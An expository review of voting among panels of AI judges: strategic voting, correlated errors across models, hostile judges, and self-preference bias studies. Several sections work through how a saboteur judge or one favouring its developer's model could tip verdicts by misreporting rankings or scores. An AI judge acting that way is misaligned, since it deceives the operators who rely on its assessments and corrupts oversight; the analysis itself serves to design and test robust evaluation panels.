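Suppose three jurors must agree unanimously to convict. Each has an independent signal that is right 80% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. If all three vote sincerely, each following her own signal, they convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. But a juror with an innocent signal affects the verdict only if the other two vote guilty. If they vote sincerely, both must have guilty signals. Two guilty signals and one innocent signal give odds of 4 to 1 in favor of guilt, a probability of 0.8. If she considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, she should therefore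 vote guilty despite her own signal.

But if every juror with an innocent signal did this, a guilty vote would carry no information, and she would have reason to trust her own signal again. In equilibrium, such a juror votes guilty with some probability *x* that leaves her indifferent between her two options. Each juror then votes guilty with probability 0.8 + 0.2*x* if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 + 0.8*x* if the defendant is innocent. For a pivotal juror with an innocent signal, guilt and innocence must be equally likely:

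$$0.2\,(0.8 + 0.2x)^2 = 0.8\,(0.2 + 0.8x)^2$$

Taking square roots gives 0.8 + 0.2*x* = 2(0.2 + 0.8*x*), so *x* = 2/7. Each juror votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 3/7, so all three wrongly convict with probability (3/7)³, or about 7.9%, almost ten times the rate under sincere voting.

The same method gives the results for larger juries:

| Jurors | Innocent convicted, sincere | Innocent convicted, strategic | Guilty convicted, sincere | Guilty convicted, strategic |
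|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.9% | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% | 32.8% | 62.8% |
| 12 | almost 0% | 13.9% | 6.9% | 62.8% |
| Very many | 0% | 15.7% | 0% | 63.0% |

When a conviction must be unanimous, a larger jury of strategic jurors convicts more innocent people. Strategic voting is still more accurate overall than sincere voting under this rule, because sincere jurors let most guilty defendants go. On a jury of three, it raises total accuracy from 75.2% to 77.6%. At that size, a unanimous strategic jury also convicts fewer innocent defendants than a sincere majority vote, which convicts 10.4% of them. On larger juries, the sincere majority vote convicts fewer, and with eleven jurors its error rate is only about 1.2% for innocent and guilty defendants alike. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) summarises the general result that non-unanimous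 rules have equilibria that reveal the truth with high probability, while strategic voting under unanimity leaves a constant chance of error.

The any-flag rule for screening content is unanimity in reverse, because a post passes only if every judge passes it. A judge that detects a violation is pivotal only when no other judge has flagged the post, which suggests that it may be mistaken. With three judges and the same assumptions, it should withhold its flag two times in seven, and missed violations would rise from 0.8% to 7.9%. This assumes that missed violations and wrongful flags are equally serious. If the judges were told to flag any post with more than a 20% chance of being a violation, they would have no reason to hold back on a panel of three. On a panel of twelve, the threshold would have to be below one in a million to have the same effect, because a lone flag would be weighed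 against eleven clean signals.

The main objection to the analysis is that real jurors talk before they vote. If the three jurors shared their signals honestly, they could all vote to convict when at least two signals pointed to guilt and to acquit otherwise. Their verdicts would then match those of a sincere majority. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication, or the possibility of a mistrial, to the model and identifies general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. In those equilibria, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule. Feddersen was not fully persuaded, and told Chen in *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

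Deliberation makes a unanimity rule work only if judges can talk to one another and are honest when they do. AI judges that answer in separate calls can't talk to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two further reasons to doubt that people vote strategically. They may be unable or unwilling to reason this way, and even a slight preference for honesty can outweigh the tiny chance of being pivotal in a large group. The second reason is weaker for a small panel, where a vote is pivotal much more often. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models vote strategically.

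### How an ignorant judge can help an informed one

Strategic voting can also protect a panel. For example, three judges with equal votes might label items "safe" or "unsafe". The first always votes "safe", the second knows the correct label and votes for it, and the third knows nothing about the item.

| The ignorant judge | Verdict on a safe item | Verdict on an unsafe item |
|---|---|---|
| votes "safe" | right | wrong |
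| abstains | right | tied |
| votes "unsafe" | right | right |

The uninformed judge does best by always voting "unsafe". Its vote cancels the partisan's "safe" vote and leaves the decision to the informed judge. This holds even if 95% of items are safe and so the uninformed judge's best guess is "safe". If it voted "safe", the panel would never catch an unsafe item.

The tactic still works when neither judge is perfect. Suppose the better-informed judge is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *r*, independently, and that half the items are safe. If both vote honestly alongside the partisan, the panel is right with probability (*p* + *r*)/2. If the weaker judge always votes against the partisan, the panel is right with probability *p*. For judges who are right 95% and 60% of the time, the tactic raises the panel's accuracy from 77.5% to 95%.

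The weaker judge must correctly identify which way the partisan leans. If it assumes the partisan favours "safe" when the partisan actually favours "unsafe", the two will label every item unsafe. But mistaking a well-informed judge for a partisan does no harm, because the two informed judges outvote the weaker one.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer developed the theory behind this example in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1995). The simplest version has no partisans. At least one voter knows whether a reform will be cheap or expensive, and the others are 90% sure that it will be expensive, which would make the status quo better. If the uninformed voters all support the status quo, any vote for the reform must come from someone who knows that it is cheap. An uninformed vote can therefore affect the outcome only when the status quo is the wrong choice. The uninformed voters can't all vote for the reform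 either, because each would then prefer to vote for the status quo. They do best by abstaining, even though voting is no burden and they clearly favour the status quo.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer then add partisans on both sides. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> be the expected shares of partisans for each candidate, *p<sub>i</sub>* the share of independents, who want the better candidate to win, and *q* the fraction of independents who know which one that is. In a large electorate where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the larger partisan share, uninformed independents vote for candidate 1 with probability

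$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_i(1-q)}$$

and otherwise abstain. Their votes offset the partisan advantage exactly. If there are too few of them to do so, they all vote for the disadvantaged candidate.

In one of the paper's examples, one side's partisans make up 36% of the electorate, the other side's make up 28%, and independents make up the remaining 36%. A tenth of the independents are informed. About a quarter of the uninformed independents vote for the side with fewer partisans, and the rest abstain. Informed independents are less than 4% of the electorate, but they decide the election by a margin of about 5% of the votes cast. In a large electorate, the better candidate almost always wins as long as there are more independents than the difference in size between the two partisan groups.

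People behave somewhat like this in experiments. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2009), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, found that volunteers adjusted their votes in the predicted direction, though not completely, and that turnout and victory margins closely tracked the theory. Scienceline (2008) describes rounds in which volunteers had to pick the correct jar of two. They knew which jar was slightly more likely to be correct and how many partisans would vote for it regardless. Volunteers with no inside information voted for the less likely jar up to 58% of the time. An AI judge on an ordinary panel would not have this information about partisans unless somebody provided it.

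### Why this fails against a judge that inverts the truth

Suppose a judge that knows the truth and always votes against it replaces the partisan. Its vote cancels the informed judge's vote on every item, so the ignorant judge always has the deciding vote. If half the items are safe, the panel will be right half the time whichever way the ignorant judge votes.

A fixed vote can offset the partisan because the partisan always votes the same way. The ignorant judge can offset a judge that inverts the truth only by voting against it on every item, which requires knowing the answer or seeing the hostile vote. If the ignorant judge has some information of its own and is right with probability *r*, it should vote honestly. The panel will then also be right with probability *r*, because the hostile vote always cancels the informed judge's vote.

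Abstention becomes useful again when informed judges outnumber hostile ones. Suppose a panel has two informed judges, one hostile judge that always votes for the wrong answer, and two uninformed judges. If the uninformed judges guess at random, the panel will be right 75% of the time. If they abstain, the informed judges win every vote two to one. A panel's operator could allow judges to answer "cannot tell", but this would help only if judges can recognize when they are uninformed.

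### When a hostile judge gains from a misleading ballot

A hostile judge may also be able to choose between voting for what it wants and misreporting its preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to rules that select one winner from voters' rankings of the alternatives. If at least three alternatives can win and no single voter dictates the result, some voter can sometimes get a better outcome by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard also proved a more general theorem that covers methods such as scoring.

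For example, suppose three judges rank responses A, B, C and D, giving 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. Two judges rank them B, A, C, D. The third honestly ranks them A, B, C, D, and wants A to win because a model from the judge's own developer wrote it. With honest ballots, B wins by 8 points to 7. If the third judge moves B to last place, B falls to 6 points and A wins with 7. The third judge already ranked A first, so it gained by lying about B, A's strongest rival.

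The theorem does not apply when only two outcomes are possible. Under majority rule between "safe" and "unsafe", a vote for "safe" can never make "safe" less likely to win. A hostile judge that wants a particular verdict can therefore do no better than to vote for it. Limiting a panel to two labels removes one form of manipulation, but the hostile vote still reduces accuracy by the amount calculated earlier.

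This exception assumes that the judge knows which verdict it wants. A saboteur that wants the panel to be wrong, but is unsure of the truth, must reason about pivotal votes just as an honest juror does. Suppose a saboteur like this joins Ben-Yashar's jury, where the other two members vote sincerely and are right 90% of the time on guilty defendants and 60% on innocent ones. When the saboteur's vote is pivotal, the defendant is more likely to be innocent, whichever signal the saboteur received, so it should always vote guilty. The jury is then right 67.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% if the saboteur always voted against its signal.

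### Large groups with opposed aims

Deng and colleagues study this kind of conflict in large groups. In their example, tenants and landlords vote on a housing tax that may raise or lower rents. Nobody knows which, but each resident has a private hunch, and the two groups want opposite decisions whatever the truth is. The same model describes a panel in which most judges want the right verdict and the rest want the wrong one.

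If the effect on rents were known, a bare majority would always win. When it is uncertain, the majority needs a larger share. If every signal is right with probability *p*, the required share is 1/(2*p*), or 62.5% when signals are right 80% of the time. The hostile share must therefore stay below 37.5%, the same limit as in the earlier calculations for large panels. Here the hostile judges do the most damage by all voting for one fixed verdict.

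Biased signals lower the limit. Suppose judges notice a warning sign in 75% of violations but also in 50% of acceptable posts. The honest judges' most robust plan is to pass every post without the sign and flag 80% of those with it. On average, 60% of honest votes are then correct for both kinds of post, so the hostile share must stay below 16.7%.

These limits rest on the strong assumptions that the group is very large, that signals are independent once the truth is fixed, and that everyone knows how reliable the signals are. Deng and colleagues also require the outcome to be stable, meaning that no set of voters, whatever its size, could gain by jointly changing their plans. Under majority voting, a stable outcome exists only above the required share, and it always gives the majority what it would want if it knew the facts. A different mechanism can sometimes work with a smaller majority,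 but Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, every mechanism fails when the two sides are close enough in size.

Partisans who always vote the same way are also easier to overcome in large groups. Han and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that if neither partisan camp can dominate the vote, a stable outcome always exists, and every stable outcome gives the verdict that an informed majority would choose. Suppose 45% of a large panel always votes "safe" and the other 55% are honest judges who are right 80% of the time. If the honest judges follow their signals, only 44% of the panel votes "unsafe" on an unsafe item, and the panel gets it wrong. But if they also vote "unsafe" on 82% of the items that look safe to them, the right verdict receives 53% of the votes on both kinds of item. Because this margin is narrow, the panel would need around 200 judges to be reliable. No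 such adjustment works against an equally large group that wants the wrong verdict and can coordinate.

The outcome depends heavily on how well that group can coordinate. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model of opposed groups but limits the size of any coalition. When signals are 80% accurate and 60% of voters are honest, just below the earlier threshold, a good outcome is stable as long as no coalition includes 30% or more of all voters. As the honest share falls towards one half, this limit falls only to 15%.

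In the stable outcome for an almost evenly divided group, half the hostile voters always choose one verdict and half always the other, so their votes cancel out. The honest voters then bring the right verdict to about 65% of all votes, and a coalition would have to switch 15% of the votes to overturn it. No smaller coalition gains by changing how it votes, so the hostile voters remain divided.

AI judges may coordinate more easily than this game-theoretic model allows. Copies of one AI model with the same instructions tend to vote the same way without communicating, so an attacker that supplied many copies would have a coalition without needing to organize it. The theorem also shows only that a good outcome can be stable, not that hostile judges would settle on it. It guarantees accuracy only as the number of voters grows without limit, so the exact calculations in the previous section are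 a better guide for a panel of three or five.

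## Measurements: how many independent votes a panel holds

A small panel gains less from each extra judge when its members are often wrong together. Researchers have measured these shared errors for many AI models. The figures vary with the task and the method, but extra judges have usually added much less than the jury theorem predicts, even when they came from different companies.

### The effective number of votes

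φ (phi) is the correlation between two judges' errors, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges err on exactly the same items. Two judges that are each wrong on 32% of items would both be wrong on about 10% of items if their errors were independent, and on about 19% if φ were 0.391.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average score would be as precise as the panel's. If every judge's score has variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, the average over *k* judges has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. For *n* independent judges the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for use in surveys:

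$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

For nine judges with φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent votes is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation moves this number toward 1/φ, here 2.56, but never above it.

| Correlation φ | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5 |
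| 0.391 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.43 |

The formula measures the precision of an average, and a majority vote can be less accurate than the formula suggests. Under the beta model used earlier, where φ is 0.29, nine judges have 2.7 effective votes and a huge panel has 3.5. Yet the huge panel is right 88.4% of the time, less often than three independent judges with the same average accuracy, who are right 89.6% of the time. The formula also doesn't show how often the panel's vote is close, and a hostile judge's power depends on that.

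### Nine judges from seven model families

Kohli measured φ for nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, on three natural language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge labels whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Every item came with labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. He drew 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among those with low, medium and high human disagreement.

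For comparison, Kohli simulated the same nine judges voting independently, drawing their votes on each item 10,000 times. The simulation kept how often each judge made each kind of mistake, such as labeling a neutral pair a contradiction, at each of the three levels of human disagreement. He also ran the nine judges on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Real panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
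|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three inference datasets, the real panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated one. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the panel with 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes on MNLI. Having the judges reason step by step lowered that to 1.94. Apart from one unstable method, more elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

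All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. Unanimity was therefore a weaker signal than it looks, since the judges were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items on which they all agreed.

Some of these errors are debatable. On 22 of the 51 items, no label had the support of half the annotators, and on average 35% of people had given the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. The judges also shared a bias toward "contradiction". They wrongly chose it on 26 of the 51 items, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole sample.

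Kohli estimates that panels of people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same datasets, roughly twice as many as the AI judges. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer is defined as whatever most annotators chose. If most annotators share a misunderstanding, an AI judge that avoids it is marked wrong. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item, instead of following particular people from one item to the next.

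His breakdown of the MNLI votes also gives a rough idea of how often one vote matters. The judges split five to four on 116 items, and the majority was right on only 46.6% of those. A saboteur that changed one vote could therefore have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one on about 54 items.

### Shared difficulty

Judges can be wrong together because some items are hard. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which reduced the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.060. So the judges shared far more errors than human disagreement can account for. Difficulty may still explain some of the remainder, because an item that people find easy may be hard for AI models.

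Zinner (2026) measured difficulty differently in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a working paper on his own research site, and reached almost the opposite result. He used an item-response model, which infers an item's difficulty from which models get it right. Across 27,842 items, the median pair of models had an agreement score of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. After the adjustment for difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018. In a newer panel of ten models, a small positive dependence between model families remained after the adjustment.

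The two results are compatible. If most models misread an item in the same way, Zinner's method classifies the item as difficult, while Kohli's records a shared error. The panel's accuracy suffers equally either way, because the majority is wrong. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy, since stronger judges might correctly handle an item that is merely hard, while fixing a shared misreading requires a judge that interprets the item differently.

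### Using the best judge instead

The best single judge beat Kohli's panel on three of the four datasets and practically matched it on MNLI. But to use this, an operator must know which judge is best, and Kohli acknowledges that finding out requires correct labels.

The best judge also changed with the task, from Qwen3-32B on MNLI to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench. An operator who chose Claude for its RewardBench score would have done worse on MNLI than with the whole panel, since Claude was right 68.3% of the time and the panel 72.0%.

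A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who cannot rank its members. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points less than their majority vote. Kohli uses this distinction between the average judge and the best one to reconcile his result with the one that made panels popular in 2024. He argues that Verga and colleagues' panel did better than an average judge, so the best judge could still do better than the panel.

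Labels can identify the best judge, but many may be needed when the top judges are close. On MNLI, Qwen3-32B led the runner-up, Llama 4 Maverick, by 1.7 points. If those two judges' errors correlate as strongly as the panel's average, it would take about 3,500 labelled items for that lead to be twice its standard error. A few hundred would be enough to confirm a lead of 6.5 points, the margin by which the best judge beat the panel on SNLI.

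Without labels, an operator cannot reliably find the most accurate judge by picking the one that agrees most often with the others, because shared errors raise agreement just as accuracy does. In Kohli's panel, the judges whose errors were most typical of the group were DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large 3. Both were less accurate than Qwen3-32B, whose errors were among the least typical. Statistical methods can estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, but they usually assume that errors are independent given the right answer. That assumption fails when models share errors, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*.

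### Different companies, similar errors

Kohli's data give little reason to expect judges from different model families to make different errors. Pairs from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When he kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

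Small models show the same pattern. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 judges with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Each judge compared another model's solution with a reference answer and marked the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers then formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. Voting added only 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89%, less than the standard error of 0.12. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 96.6% of the time.

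The selection of judges probably contributed to this result. According to the accuracy figures in *SLMJURY*, the top five were three models from Microsoft's Phi-4 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, so every jury contained at least two models from the same family. The top models also shared a weakness, scoring 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

### Whether better models share more errors

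Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on one run by the company Hugging Face. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

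Kim and colleagues then estimated that sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more of this agreement on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 more on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. They estimated that two models of average accuracy on Helm would choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and two models each one standard deviation more accurate about 74% of the time. They found the same tendency in 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

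Models from different companies can also be closely related, or appear to be. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

Their measure cannot replace φ in the formula for effective votes. It leaves out how often both models are wrong, and it is uninformative when a panel has only two labels, because two wrong judges then always agree.

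Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that avoids some of these problems, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It compares the agreement they observe, *c*<sub>obs</sub>, with the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy, *c*<sub>exp</sub>:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

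If two models are independent and each is right on 70% of four-option questions, both will be right on 49% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 3%, so their expected agreement is 52%. If they agree on 76% instead, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Where possible, CAPA uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so a narrow preference counts differently from a confident one. For two equally accurate judges that give yes-or-no verdicts, CAPA equals φ.

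Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. On both question sets, models in more accurate bands made more similar errors. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now well over a year old. Faulty answer keys could account for some of the trend. If the key to a question is wrong, strong models that all find the right answer will appear to share an error, while weaker models' answers will vary more. The trend is also only in how similar the errors are, so a stronger pair of models can have more similar errors and still be wrong together less often, because each makes fewer mistakes.

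### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also distort a judge's marks. A judge with no reference answer will accept a model's mistake if it would make the same mistake itself. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the other answers as right or wrong without reference answers.

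Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%. Across all the models, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the judge's marks averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They note that they have not shown causation, which would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

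Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they marked models against a judge's answers instead of the correct ones. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A panel whose members share the judge's mistakes would make both errors. Excluding a judge from marking its own developer's models would remove only part of the problem.

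### Detecting shared errors without labels

Measuring φ requires correct answers, which an operator seldom has for the items a panel is actually judging. Gorbett and colleagues looked for a substitute in a simple setting, where two models each accept or reject the same list of claims. They call it false agreement when both accept a false claim. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

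$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is what shared errors add. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but reducing the share of false claims each model accepts to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

This helps to explain what Gorbett and colleagues found when they paired 15 open models from five families. They tested the models' text answers and also probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but false agreement was only slightly lower, at 8.9% instead of 9.8%. With another kind, false agreement was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% instead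 of 8.4%, even though their correlation was lower. A judge from another family may be different but also less accurate, and the lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of the difference.

Gorbett and colleagues looked for shared errors without labels by pairing each claim with its opposite. For example, 61 cannot be both smaller and larger than 72, so a model that accepts both claims has made a mistake, whichever claim is true. If two models both accept both claims, they have made the same error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement, which the researchers call the consistency floor.

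Suppose two models assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, while the real rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim. Its answers are wrong but consistent with each other, so without labels they look the same as correct ones.

A low floor therefore doesn't prove that a panel is reliable. Models that developers have trained to answer consistently can have a floor near zero and still share many errors. A hostile judge can likewise avoid detection by accepting the false claim and rejecting its opposite. A high floor, however, is strong evidence that a panel is unreliable. In the worst cases, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, and the floor alone proved that at least 11% were.

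The floor gives the minimum number of shared errors but does not identify the consistent ones. To find them, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activity to rank jointly accepted claims by their risk of being false. On data like its training data, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On unfamiliar datasets, the detectors' rate was only 64–66%. A score based on the probes' confidence reached 77% on familiar data and needed no labels beyond those used to fit the probes.

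### Eight AI reviewers at scientific conferences

Peer review is a harder test, because reviewers must find weaknesses and nobody has an answer key. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had panels of up to eight AI reviewers from different families assess 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. They compared the results with recorded human judgments at each stage, from independent reviews through the authors' rebuttals and the reviewers' discussion to the area chair's decision on each paper.

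Individually, the AI reviewers' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as other humans' scores did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of people. Even their pooled reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This is more worrying for anyone who uses a panel to catch problems, because no aggregation rule can recover a weakness that none of the reviewers mentioned.

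The reviewers moved together through rebuttal, discussion and decision, and these later stages did not correct their shared errors. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more diverse set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Wei and colleagues' figure of 2.4 to 3.0 is in different units from Kohli's 2.18. Kohli counts independent votes, while Wei and colleagues count human reviewers, who also share some errors with each other.

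AI reviewers don't always agree, either. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six of them rated the same 150 papers, and the rank correlation between two models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 means the same order. But three of the six rated at least 96% of the papers "weak accept" or higher. A majority vote of those three would accept at least 97% of the papers, regardless of how they ranked them. For comparison, the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted 27.4% of valid submissions in 2026.

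### What agreement with human ratings can show

Human reviewers are a noisy standard. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two, across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027. On a smaller sample, the correlation was 0.25 for a single human reviewer and a median of 0.35 for 20 AI models. Most of the models therefore predicted the other reviewers' average better than a fellow reviewer did, but they may not have assessed the papers better. A single reviewer's rating includes personal taste and luck, which a model can avoid without understanding the paper better.

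How researchers combine the human ratings also affects the result. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when people disagree, comparing AI judges with the pooled human labels often makes the judges appear to match or surpass people. For example, suppose people and an AI judge are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and all err independently. Two people will agree with each other 68% of the time, but the judge will agree with the majority of three people 73.8% of the time. The judge looks better than a person only because pooling has removed some of the human error from the labels it is compared with.

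A high agreement score can also hide a bias. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 for agreement with the average human score on 504 conference papers, while a human reviewer scored 0.835. The measure is 1 minus the distance between the two scores, so a reviewer that gave every paper a middling score could also do well. *Style over Substance?* warns that high agreement does not rule out a systematic bias towards certain ways of writing. If all the judges on a panel share that bias, averaging their scores will preserve it.

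An AI judge that departs from human ratings is not necessarily wrong. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure the researchers could construct. If that holds for conference papers, the models may have been right in some of the cases that Wei and colleagues counted as shared errors, and the AI reviewers may have raised valid concerns that no human did. But a reviewer can write a good review and still give an inaccurate score. To find out whether the models or the people are right, researchers need items with a known answer, such as papers with a deliberately inserted mistake.

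## Bias studies: whether AI judges have interests in the verdict

The saboteur in the calculations and the partisan in the game theory were assumptions. Studies of bias in AI judges give some evidence that real judges can have an interest in the verdict, because many models rate their own answers too highly. But these studies do not show a judge choosing its vote for its effect on the panel's verdict.

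### How to tell a bias from a strategy

A judge can lean towards one verdict without any interest in who benefits. The judges on Kohli's panel chose "contradiction" too often, which is a fixed bias. A judge is biased towards its own output if it rates its own answer higher than an equally good answer by another model. A strategic judge also takes the other votes or the aggregation rule into account.

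A researcher can test for self-preference by replacing the judge's own answer with an equally good one from another model. To test for strategic voting, the researcher should keep the answers the same and change what the judge is told about the other votes or the voting rule, since bias alone gives the judge no reason to change its vote.

The second test may not distinguish a strategic judge from a biased one in a majority vote between two answers. A judge that wants its own answer to win does best by voting for it whatever the others do, so both kinds of judge vote the same way. Scores can distinguish them. Suppose three judges rate two answers from 0 to 10 and the higher average wins. Two of them give the third judge's own answer a 7 and its rival a 9. If the third judge is biased and reports 9 for its own answer and 8 for the rival, the rival still wins by 8.7 to 7.7. A strategic judge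 would report 10 and 0, and its own answer would win by 8 to 6.

### Twenty judges and their own answers

A model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) compared the scores, from 1 to 5, that models gave their own summaries of articles with those they gave other models' summaries. If GPT-4 gave its own summary a 3 and Claude 2's a 2, Claude's normalised score was 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. That score alone does not show whether GPT-4 was biased or had written the better summary.

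Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

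Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they marked one answer as the target in each pair of other models' answers and counted how often the judge chose it both times. The bias score is the first rate minus the second. They also measured how often each judge picked the better answer when the two answers' scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

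| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Bias score (points) | Accuracy on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 | 85% |
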